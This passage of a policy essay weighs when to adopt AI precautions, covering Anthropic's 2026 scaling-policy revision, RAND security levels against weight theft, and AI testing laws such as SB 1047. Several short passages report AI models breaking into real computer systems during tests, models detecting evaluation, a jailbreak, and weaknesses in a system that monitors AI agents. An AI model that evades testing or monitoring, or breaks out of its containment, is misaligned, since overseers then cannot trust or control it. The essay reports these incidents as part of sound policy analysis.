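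However, the model assumes a single company and a regulator that can see how far the company has scaled up and enforce the cap. With several companies in several countries, a cap on one may let another take the lead. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They apply their ideas to a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They consider the request premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. But hindsight alone does not show that the request was a bad decision in 2023, and a pause might have allowed useful safety work.

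### Triggers

A trigger is an observable event that people agree in advance will start, tighten or end a precaution. Triggers let people with different timelines support the same policy. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2045 can accept a strict rule that applies only once AI has a certain dangerous ability, because they expect the rule to impose almost no burden for many years. The same rule can satisfy someone who expects powerful AI in 2028, because they expect it to apply soon.

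A conditional commitment is a promise that applies if a specified condition is met. A reader commenting on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quoted one definition, under which certain safeguards must be in place if a model has a certain capability, and the developer will delay the model if necessary to have them ready. Readers disagreed about whether this meant a company should delay even if its competitors did not.

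Sarma and colleagues tie security measures to what a model can do and labour policy to measured economic effects. They add that officials need access to unreleased models and should ask whether a new ability gives attackers an advantage over defenders. They also argue that support for research, training and computing infrastructure should not depend on any trigger, because stopping and restarting long projects is expensive.

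They also give two examples of events that should make planners reconsider long timelines: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Yet Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would automatically trigger a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues would use indicators to prompt a reassessment rather than to determine its result.

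Their second example shows the difficulty. Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), includes the fact that the company's model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. If leading a task means substantially automating it, that is about halfway to RAND's threshold, but a company that wanted to avoid the threshold could easily argue that "leads" means something else.

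Discretion has its own weakness, because the people who conduct a reassessment may have strong reasons to find that nothing needs to change, especially if their company is close to releasing a profitable model. A better compromise is to decide in advance what happens when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic did this in October 2024, when it began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from a dangerous threshold. It has applied safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. This works well for safeguards that impose little burden, but if the required response were to stop development, every ambiguous test could halt the company's work.

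### Expiry dates

An expiry date is a trigger that depends only on the calendar. It limits the losses from a false alarm, as the review after year 3 did in the earlier security example, and it works even if people disagree about what AI can do.

The main question is whether critics must win the argument to end a measure at review, or supporters must win it to renew the measure. Letting the measure lapse by default is safer when needless precaution would be the worse mistake, and letting it continue is safer when the danger is irreversible.

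Expiry dates do not always end measures. In 2001 Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. It made most of them permanent in 2006 and repeatedly extended others until they lapsed in 2020. A temporary AI law could become permanent in the same way, or lapse during an election campaign just as the danger was becoming real. Legislators can reduce both risks by setting the law to expire after a scheduled assessment and by stating what evidence would justify renewal.

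### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic's safety policy is the industry's longest-running test of conditional commitments. It was the first policy of its kind, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, and 11 other companies have adopted similar ones. The 2023 version set out levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. It detailed the next safeguards but left the later ones largely undefined. Anthropic called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, and many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary.

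On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out both what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could double the pace of AI progress, for example, it recommends that the industry adopt security that would probably have to withstand even hackers backed by leading states. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, monitoring of all critical development work and published reports on risk.

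Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs. It makes no such promise for a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is probably the situation where a delay would hurt Anthropic most.

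Anthropic said that the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected and that governments had acted slowly. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. If careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

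Williams and Freund also report that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. A company may therefore be less honest about a danger if acknowledging it would trigger such measures. The new risk reports, due every three to six months, allow Anthropic to say that a risk is too high without having to pause.

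Critics reply that this is the problem with them. They argue that a pause would have shown governments and competitors that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas a report that admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will have much less effect. Williams and Freund share this worry and fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still came to see the revision fairly favourably, because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

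### Promises made years ahead

Anthropic abandoned its commitment because models were improving faster than the tests, government action and cooperation between companies that the original plan relied on, not because powerful AI was taking longer than expected. The promises in its 2023 policy depended on what AI could do, but by 2026 Anthropic's willingness to keep them depended largely on what competitors and governments were doing. A better promise would have included those conditions prominently from the beginning.

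The old policy had an escape clause, but it was in a footnote. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version extended it to any competitor about to reach one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led work on the revision, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself more tightly than it had.

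The commitments that lasted were near-term, detailed and not too burdensome. Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards in place although it was unsure that its models required them, and it has promised to keep protections at least as strong. But in the month it activated them, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that such insiders had little effect on the particular dangers the standard was meant to prevent. That may be right, but when a company rewrites a promise just as it comes due, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is correcting the promise or retreating from it.

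Promises about a distant stage are easy to make, and the people who make them may not be the ones who have to keep them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. Those commitments also lacked the time-consistency that Koh and Sanguanmoo require, because Anthropic could later decide that it would be better off without them, and nobody else could enforce them.

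Anthropic can still change its policy easily. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. The policy's later changelog lists four more versions between April and July 2026. A notice period of several months, or a requirement that an outside body consent to changes, would make the commitments more credible but somewhat less flexible.

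Anthropic now relies more on public goals that it does not treat as binding, with target dates a few months or years away. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company met one of these goals almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards. Short-term goals are easier to define and check than promises about models several generations away. But Anthropic chooses the goals and grades itself, and a company can meet every goal while the danger grows faster than its defences.

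Anthropic has still taken costly precautions since the revision. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in November that the company had activated part of the policy. Later, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, although it had dropped its general promise to pause. Competitors and governments cannot base their plans on a voluntary delay as they could on a binding rule, because they do not know whether Anthropic will delay again when it has more to lose from doing so.

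## Tightening security at AI companies before the threat is certain

Clark's first example of a precaution that people might regret was a massive increase in security at the leading AI companies. The main purpose of such security is to stop anyone from copying a model's weights. According to estimates in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with such a model's weights could run it for less than half a cent per 750 words. The company that trained the model could not monitor use of the stolen copy, block dangerous requests to it or withdraw it.

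Nobody can undo the leak or theft of a model's weights. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights have leaked. Deliberate theft is harder to document, and Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. This is only weak reassurance, because a competent spy agency would keep a theft secret.

The harm from stealing a model depends on how far it is ahead of the models anyone can download. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on Anthropic's assessment of its own risks, the freely available model GLM 5.3 is about as capable as Claude Mythos 5. If that is right, guarding Mythos's weights now protects Anthropic's business more than it protects the public.

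RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some of the methods behind a strong model can leak in a brief conversation, and a rival with enough chips could use them to train its own model without stealing the weights. Securing the weights therefore mostly delays rivals. A delay of a few months may make little difference in ordinary competition, but it could be extremely important if the stolen model could do AI research by itself.

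### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels (SLs) by the strongest attacker each should stop. The measures are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also needs everything from SL1 to SL3.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that require more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Physical security keys, few and monitored copies of the weights, outside reviews |
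| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Several people's approval for sensitive access, software that makes copying difficult, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by leading states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, chips that keep weights encrypted in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated network, tightly restricted suppliers, eight independent layers |

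The lower levels consist mainly of good practice that many organisations already follow. Bengio and colleagues think companies could make some improvements relatively quickly. But developers have not always had even the basics in place. According to *Security*, a talk on protecting weights and data centres, they sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

The upper security levels take years to reach. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected companies to need help from the national security community. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, have since drafted requirements for the slowest parts, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. They imagine an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Current AI chips lack some of the necessary protections, and a company that wants them has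 to approach the manufacturer during the chip's design. The group behind the draft wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

RAND normally advises companies to complete one security level before investing in the next. It makes an exception for a company that must climb several levels within a few years, which may have to start the slowest advanced measures while it is still finishing the basic ones. Someone with short timelines would follow the exception.

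The top security levels might not work. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Beyond that, some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If either group is right, the most expensive measures are a poor investment regardless of when powerful AI arrives.

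### What the costs are known to be

Restricted access is the easiest drawback to establish, because the security measures are designed to restrict it. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. Under the SL5 draft, people with the most sensitive access would undergo deep background checks and intensive monitoring, work in pairs in secure areas, and accept restrictions after they leave the company.

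These rules would presumably slow research, but there is little evidence of how much. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than lower levels do, and its experts' estimates of the cost varied widely. In 2026 Anthropic ran some of its work in prototype isolated environments to measure the lost productivity. It described the experiment in the October update to its public safety roadmap but did not give the result.

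The drawback of isolated networks is clearer. In the SL5 draft, each store of weights sits in one building, and any transfer above a strict limit has to be made on encrypted physical media. Companies that train one model across several data centres might be unable to continue doing so, or might have to carry drives between sites every day to keep the copies synchronized. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open problem.

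A company also cannot sell access to a model over the internet if the model runs on a network with no internet connection. Thiergart and colleagues therefore mainly have in mind a company that is close to automating AI research and would gain more from using its model internally than from selling access to it. If that stage is 20 years away, isolating the network now would cut the company off from its main source of income.

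Clark claimed that strict security would make life extremely unpleasant for staff and that people would resign over it. The first claim is plausible, given the monitoring and restrictions involved, but Clark offered no evidence for either. Anthropic's account of the measures it introduced in 2025 does not mention departures or morale.

Anthropic narrowed its own security standard just before having to meet it, which is some evidence of pressure to relax the rules but not yet the backlash Clark predicted. Anthropic's 2025 protections are still in place, but they are well short of the extreme security Clark described, so they hardly test the prediction.

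Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a company that invests heavily in security loses ground to rivals that do not. The company also bears only a fraction of the harm a theft could do. Suppose a theft would cost the company 10 and everyone else 70, and preventing it costs 20. The company would regret paying, even though society as a whole would gain 60. A legal requirement could remove much of this conflict. Amodei now proposes one in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would include strong protection for weights, regular simulated attacks and cooperation with the government against major attackers.

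### Anthropic's precaution of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which requires protections against theft of the model's weights and against misuse. The standard was meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. The model did clearly better than its predecessor on relevant tests, and some outside testers said it behaved differently from any model they had tried.

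Anthropic acted before it was sure that Opus 4 had reached the threshold because it wanted the protections in place before they became essential and expected to need practice with them. In its announcement, the company said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. An employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Company devices block unapproved software. Some changes to sensitive code need additional review, and Claude helps with routine reviews to save time.

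The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours at 1 gigabit per second, but would need about six months at 1 megabit per second, which gives the company far longer to notice. Anthropic's first limits were preliminary, and the company did not yet claim that they made theft very difficult. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits could be extremely useful without hampering legitimate work, while others expected them to severely harm that work and achieve little.

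A model that serves many customers has to send out a lot of data, and a thief could try to hide the model's weights in that data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a model's output to lengthen a covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years. By October 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether output comes from a particular set of weights.

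To prevent misuse, Anthropic added classifiers, which are AI models that read requests and answers and block help with biological weapons. They sometimes block legitimate work, so Anthropic lets some vetted organisations bypass them. Anthropic described the extra computing they required as moderate and expected mistakes to affect only a narrow range of traffic, but its report included no figure for either. About 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs, at the bottom of the 5% to 10% range expected under the standard.

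Judging by later models, the precaution seems to have been early but not unnecessary. By February 2026 Anthropic said its most powerful models could give significant help with chemical or biological weapons, in nearly the same words as the threshold. This was a judgment and had not been proven, because the laboratory trial Anthropic had supported gave ambiguous results. If the judgment was right, Anthropic activated the protections at most about nine months before it needed them. If it had started work in February 2026 and taken another 20 months, they would not have been ready until late 2027.

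The protections also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the classifiers did not run on conversations with the contractors who rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access without the classifiers. Outside vendors had vetted them, many without screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about.

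This mistake tested what would happen without the classifiers. According to rud.is, Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept, flagged 62 that were not deliberate tests, and found no worrying misuse in them. That is slight evidence that the classifiers were not yet needed, but the users were paid contractors, who are not typical of people who might seek a weapon. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic had to reconstruct it afterwards.

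### How close companies are to stopping a state

ASL-3 was never meant to stop state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and since May 2025 it has also excluded insiders with sophisticated access. RAND includes insiders among the threats SL3 should stop, partly because the same measures stop hackers who take over an employee's account. ASL-3 is therefore probably weaker than SL3.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that no leading developer could yet withstand state attackers using long chains of previously unknown software flaws. It expected the problem to get harder because new data centres give attackers more places to break in and AI is improving faster than defences. Anthropic has also made it harder to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers. That precaution makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison, which increases the need to secure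 them.

Outsiders agree that companies are far from this goal. Nevo wrote that even if US security depended on protecting the country's AI systems against hostile states, the United States would still be years away from doing so. At the time, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had made no concrete security commitments for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) concludes that companies face threats from states that no company can handle alone.

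Outsiders can't easily judge how well any company's defences work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic only 10% for setting measurable security targets, because the company indicated how much effort it would make but not what level of protection it had to achieve. The August report lists ten controls on access to weights but redacts its caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Companies have good reasons to hide weaknesses from attackers, but secrecy also makes it easy for them to overstate their progress. An employee of METR who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents found several new weaknesses, and the company has fixed only some of them.

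Anthropic's plans have slowly moved towards stronger isolation. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might be developed. By October it had identified which systems would take longest to change and was starting to introduce some of the necessary controls. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The prototype lacked physical security to match because the company had prioritized other work.

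### Which measures depend on early arrival

Most measures up to SL3 are worth having on any timeline, because criminals, careless contractors and faulty settings already cause security problems. In April 2026 contractors exploited a flaw in a data platform and gained access to several Anthropic models, including an unreleased one, but did not reach the weights. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models broke into real computer systems because a misconfigured test environment had been left connected to the internet. Better access rules and properly separated networks would have helped in these cases even if AI never improved again. Limits on outgoing data, at least mild ones, are also worth having, since they forced Anthropic to learn how data left its systems, which made attacks easier to detect.

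The same is true of some shared work. Gekker and colleagues asked industry, government and civil society leaders which security projects would achieve the most for their cost. The top three were a public library of security tools, standards for simulated attacks, and plans for responding to incidents. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells simulated attacks to AI companies, so the ranking of those standards deserves some caution. But all three projects are cheap compared with a new data centre, and companies could use them immediately.

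The case for full isolation depends on powerful AI arriving early. The case for SL4 depends on this only partly, because its hardware protections also stop ordinary theft, but its restrictions on staff are harder to justify while a stolen model would give a rival only a few months' advantage.

Preparing to isolate systems is a much safer bet than isolating them immediately. Suppose isolation costs a company 10 units a year, preparation costs 1 a year, and theft of a dangerous model after three years would cost 80. A company that isolates its systems immediately pays 30 over those three years and ends up 50 better off than if it had done nothing. If the danger does not appear within 20 years, it wastes 200, so immediate isolation is worthwhile only if the probability of danger after three years is above 200/250, or 80%. A company that prepares, and isolates its systems only for the last six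 months before the danger, pays 8 and ends up 72 better off. If the danger does not appear within 20 years, it wastes 20, so preparation is worthwhile if the probability is above 20/92, or about 22%.

With these figures, if the danger comes from an Automated Coder, a company should prepare whichever of the AI Futures Project's three forecasters it believes, but it should isolate systems immediately only if it believes Kokotajlo. Preparation is worth this much only if the company recognises the danger six months ahead and is then willing to act.

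Nevo proposes that the American government prepare in stages, beginning with a study and small pilot sites that can run models but not train them. Full-scale SL5 data centres would follow, costing tens of billions of dollars. The early stages would not slow anyone down and would show whether the later ones are practical. Construction is the step a government could most regret. It could wait to build until the pilots have worked, but each year of waiting would also delay the protection.

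If the shortest timelines are right, even security work that starts now may finish too late. Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target for greatly strengthening its ordinary security is July 2027, and the SL5 option will not exist before 2028. Someone who shares that forecast should therefore focus mostly on measures that take weeks or months, such as giving fewer people access to the weights and lowering the limits on outgoing data, even where these annoy staff and slow research.

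## Requiring tests before a model is released

California's SB 1047, the bill Clark cited as a warning about compulsory testing, passed in August 2024, and the governor vetoed it a month later. By June 2026, Anthropic, one of the companies the bill targeted, was asking Congress for rules that were stricter in some ways.

### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety plan that included a testing procedure.

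Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". These harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human supervision. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer would have been barred from releasing the model.

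The bill was milder than the law Clark had in mind. Developers would have run their own tests and kept records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them. Starting in January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each company's compliance once a year, but nobody outside the company would have had to approve a model before its release. For the most serious violations, the state could have sought up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for repeat violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

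### Why the governor vetoed it

Two of Governor Gavin Newsom's objections to the bill would have applied no matter when it took effect. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model in a risky setting.

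Other objections did concern timing. Newsom called AI "a technology still in its infancy", noted that methods of preventing catastrophe were changing rapidly, and wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities. But he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He was therefore arguing that the state did not yet know how to regulate AI well, rather than that the danger was decades away. The office of Sen. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, complained in a reply that Newsom treated the risks as urgent while calling for caution, and that the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions.

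The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements "premature" and feared they would stifle American progress. Anthropic (2024) made the timing argument in more detail in a July letter to a legislative committee, saying that the best ways to make AI safe were still a matter of original research. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's own safety policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic thought detailed rules might lock the industry into poor practices, so it wanted the state to let companies decide what to put in their safety plans and to hold them liable for actual catastrophes.

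Legislators adopted many of Anthropic's changes and dropped a proposed new regulatory division. In an August letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. In the same letter, it forecast that serious misuse of AI might be possible in as little as one to three years and that detailed rules might make sense in as little as two to three.

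### Laws that require disclosure

Three states have since passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They require leading developers to publish their safety policies, describe the abilities and test results of new models, and report serious incidents (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Illinois will also require outside audits.

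These laws impose few burdens, but companies can comply without revealing much. Bullock's example is Elon Musk's company xAI, whose published safety policy describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms. California has no realistic way to demand more. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it also wanted developers to be required to describe their tests in more detail. Bullock expects problems with the Illinois audits too, because companies will choose and pay their own auditors, giving auditors an incentive to compete by being lenient.

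### Amodei's argument for binding tests

In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei defends the choice of disclosure first and explains why it is no longer enough:

1. In 2023 and 2024 people could foresee serious dangers from AI, but not their exact form or the best ways to test for them and reduce them.
2. Laws written at that stage would probably have created pointless work and missed some of the most important dangers.
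3. Disclosure would give the public and scientists evidence, which legislators could later use to write better laws.
4. That evidence has now arrived, most clearly with Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability showed that AI can threaten national security.
5. Governments should therefore require outside tests of the most powerful models and be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones, as they do with aircraft.

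Amodei supports the claim about early laws with Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy. If the company fixes a list of requirements for future models, he writes, 95% of the effort may well go to requirements that matter very little, while the list leaves out some of the biggest dangers. A law is much harder to change than a company's policy. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on, and the technology is hard to control by the time they are clear.

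This is a good argument against detailed rules, but it fits SB 1047 poorly. The bill's critical harms correspond closely to three of the four dangers on Anthropic's 2026 list: biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For the fourth, automated AI research, the bill still required developers to test whether a model could help create another dangerous model. It also left much of the safety plan to the companies, which Anthropic counted in the bill's favour in its August letter.

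The claim about disclosure is also weaker than it looks, because disclosure laws did not obviously produce the evidence that changed Amodei's position. In his account, the decisive evidence was Mythos Preview, and Anthropic was publishing test results for its models before any state required it. Disclosure laws may yet produce evidence about less open companies.

### What Anthropic proposes

In *Advanced AI Framework*, published alongside the essay, Anthropic (2026) proposes tests for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The rules would apply to developers that meet both of these conditions:

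- they develop models that require more than 10²⁵ training operations;
- they earn more than $500 million a year from AI, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The computing threshold is a tenth of SB 1047's, but the financial thresholds exempt smaller companies, including any that build a dangerous model cheaply. One of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 was that it left the same gap.

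Within six months of the law's enactment, each covered developer would have to start using an independent evaluator regularly. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and would publish its own view of the risks. Anthropic admits that a mature evaluator industry does not yet exist and that companies might seek out the most lenient evaluators. It suggests the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

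The details are weaker than the comparison with aircraft implies. The proposal requires regular outside evaluation, but does not clearly require an evaluator to finish before each release. It gives legislators a range of options for blocking unsafe models. An agency could fine a developer, stop it from releasing further models until the developer corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Legislators could make the agency go to court first and forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. These limits would make political abuse harder, but a dangerous model might reach the public before anyone could stop it.

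### What the federal government has done

In May 2026, after Mythos raised concerns about cyberattacks, the Trump administration considered making companies get government clearance before releasing some models, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The executive order President Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory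 licensing, and its tests cover only one of Anthropic's four risks.

Ten days later the government effectively blocked a model anyway. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff. In practice the company had to withdraw Fable 5 from everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

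Bullock objects that officials had to improvise the block, using powers designed for other purposes and giving the company no due process, but takes no position on whether the block was justified. The episode supports the claim in *Radical Optionality*, which Bullock co-wrote, that an unprepared government will regulate more harshly in an emergency. But it is only one case, and officials with a formal power to block models might block them more often.

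Congress has not enacted such a power, but Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed one in the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the very largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside evaluator. The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional suspension would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds, which would leave less room for improvised bans. However, the act would override the disclosure and audit rules in California, New York and Illinois.

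The bill was waiting in committee in September, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). By 1 December, Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI that helps to build its successors.

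Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for rules on the most advanced models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain.

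| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who tests or checks | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Developer, with a yearly outside audit | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Passed | Developer, with outside audits in Illinois | The laws rely mainly on disclosure |
| Executive order | In force | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None |
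| Anthropic's proposal | Not enacted | Developer and an independent evaluator | Several options, with limits on the agency |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | In committee | Developer and, for the largest companies, a licensed evaluator | Temporary emergency orders |

### What testing costs

The tests are probably affordable for the companies these laws would cover. In 2024 Anthropic, which had already applied its own policy to two major product launches, called it a reasonable burden for any company that could spend $100 million on training a model. An outside evaluation that cost $10 million a year would take 1% of the research budget of a company at Anthropic's $1 billion threshold. The government would also need to pay for its own experts. The draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

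Delay is the more serious drawback. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models so often that a 30-day test would take up most or all of the time between releases. Companies could still release as many models a year, because they could build the next one while the government tested the last. But customers would get each model a month later, and a foreign rival that skipped the tests would gain a month in the market. Under the 90-day test in the earlier drafts, a company might have two or three newer models ready before the government finished testing the first.

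Shorter tests also reveal less about a model's risks. A 30-day limit leaves little time for laboratory trials like Anthropic's and favours the quick tests that can no longer show that a model's biological risk is low. Legislators who want conclusive results would have to accept much longer delays, which people would regret more than short ones if the models turned out to be safe.

### What testing can miss

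A test before release may come too late for a model that is dangerous when used inside the company. An AI that automates research can speed up the development of its successors even if it is never released. SB 1047 and the FRONTIER Act cover some internal use, while the executive order concerns access before release.

Tests can also give false reassurance. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and users may find ways around a model's safeguards that the testers missed. The trouble over Fable 5 involved such a "jailbreak", and the government acted after the model was already public. A power to withdraw models is therefore a useful addition to testing, except where the weights are public.

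Anthropic's misconfigured security tests caused harm in 2026, and so did tests at OpenAI. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its most advanced models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will create more opportunities for such accidents unless it also sets rules for containing the models. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add such rules to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

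Reporting rules could miss these accidents too. Anthropic's proposal would require companies to report stolen or maliciously altered weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A break-in that injured nobody and involved no deception would probably not count. SB 1047's broader definition included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill also gave companies 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in Anthropic's proposal.

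### Whether waiting was right

Anthropic's 2024 forecasts held up well. About 20 months after the August letter, Mythos Preview convinced many officials that AI could enable serious cyberattacks. Amodei called for binding rules after 22 months, slightly sooner than the two to three years given in the letter. People who favoured waiting can argue that legislators now know much more about the dangers, and that California probably lost little direct protection in the meantime.

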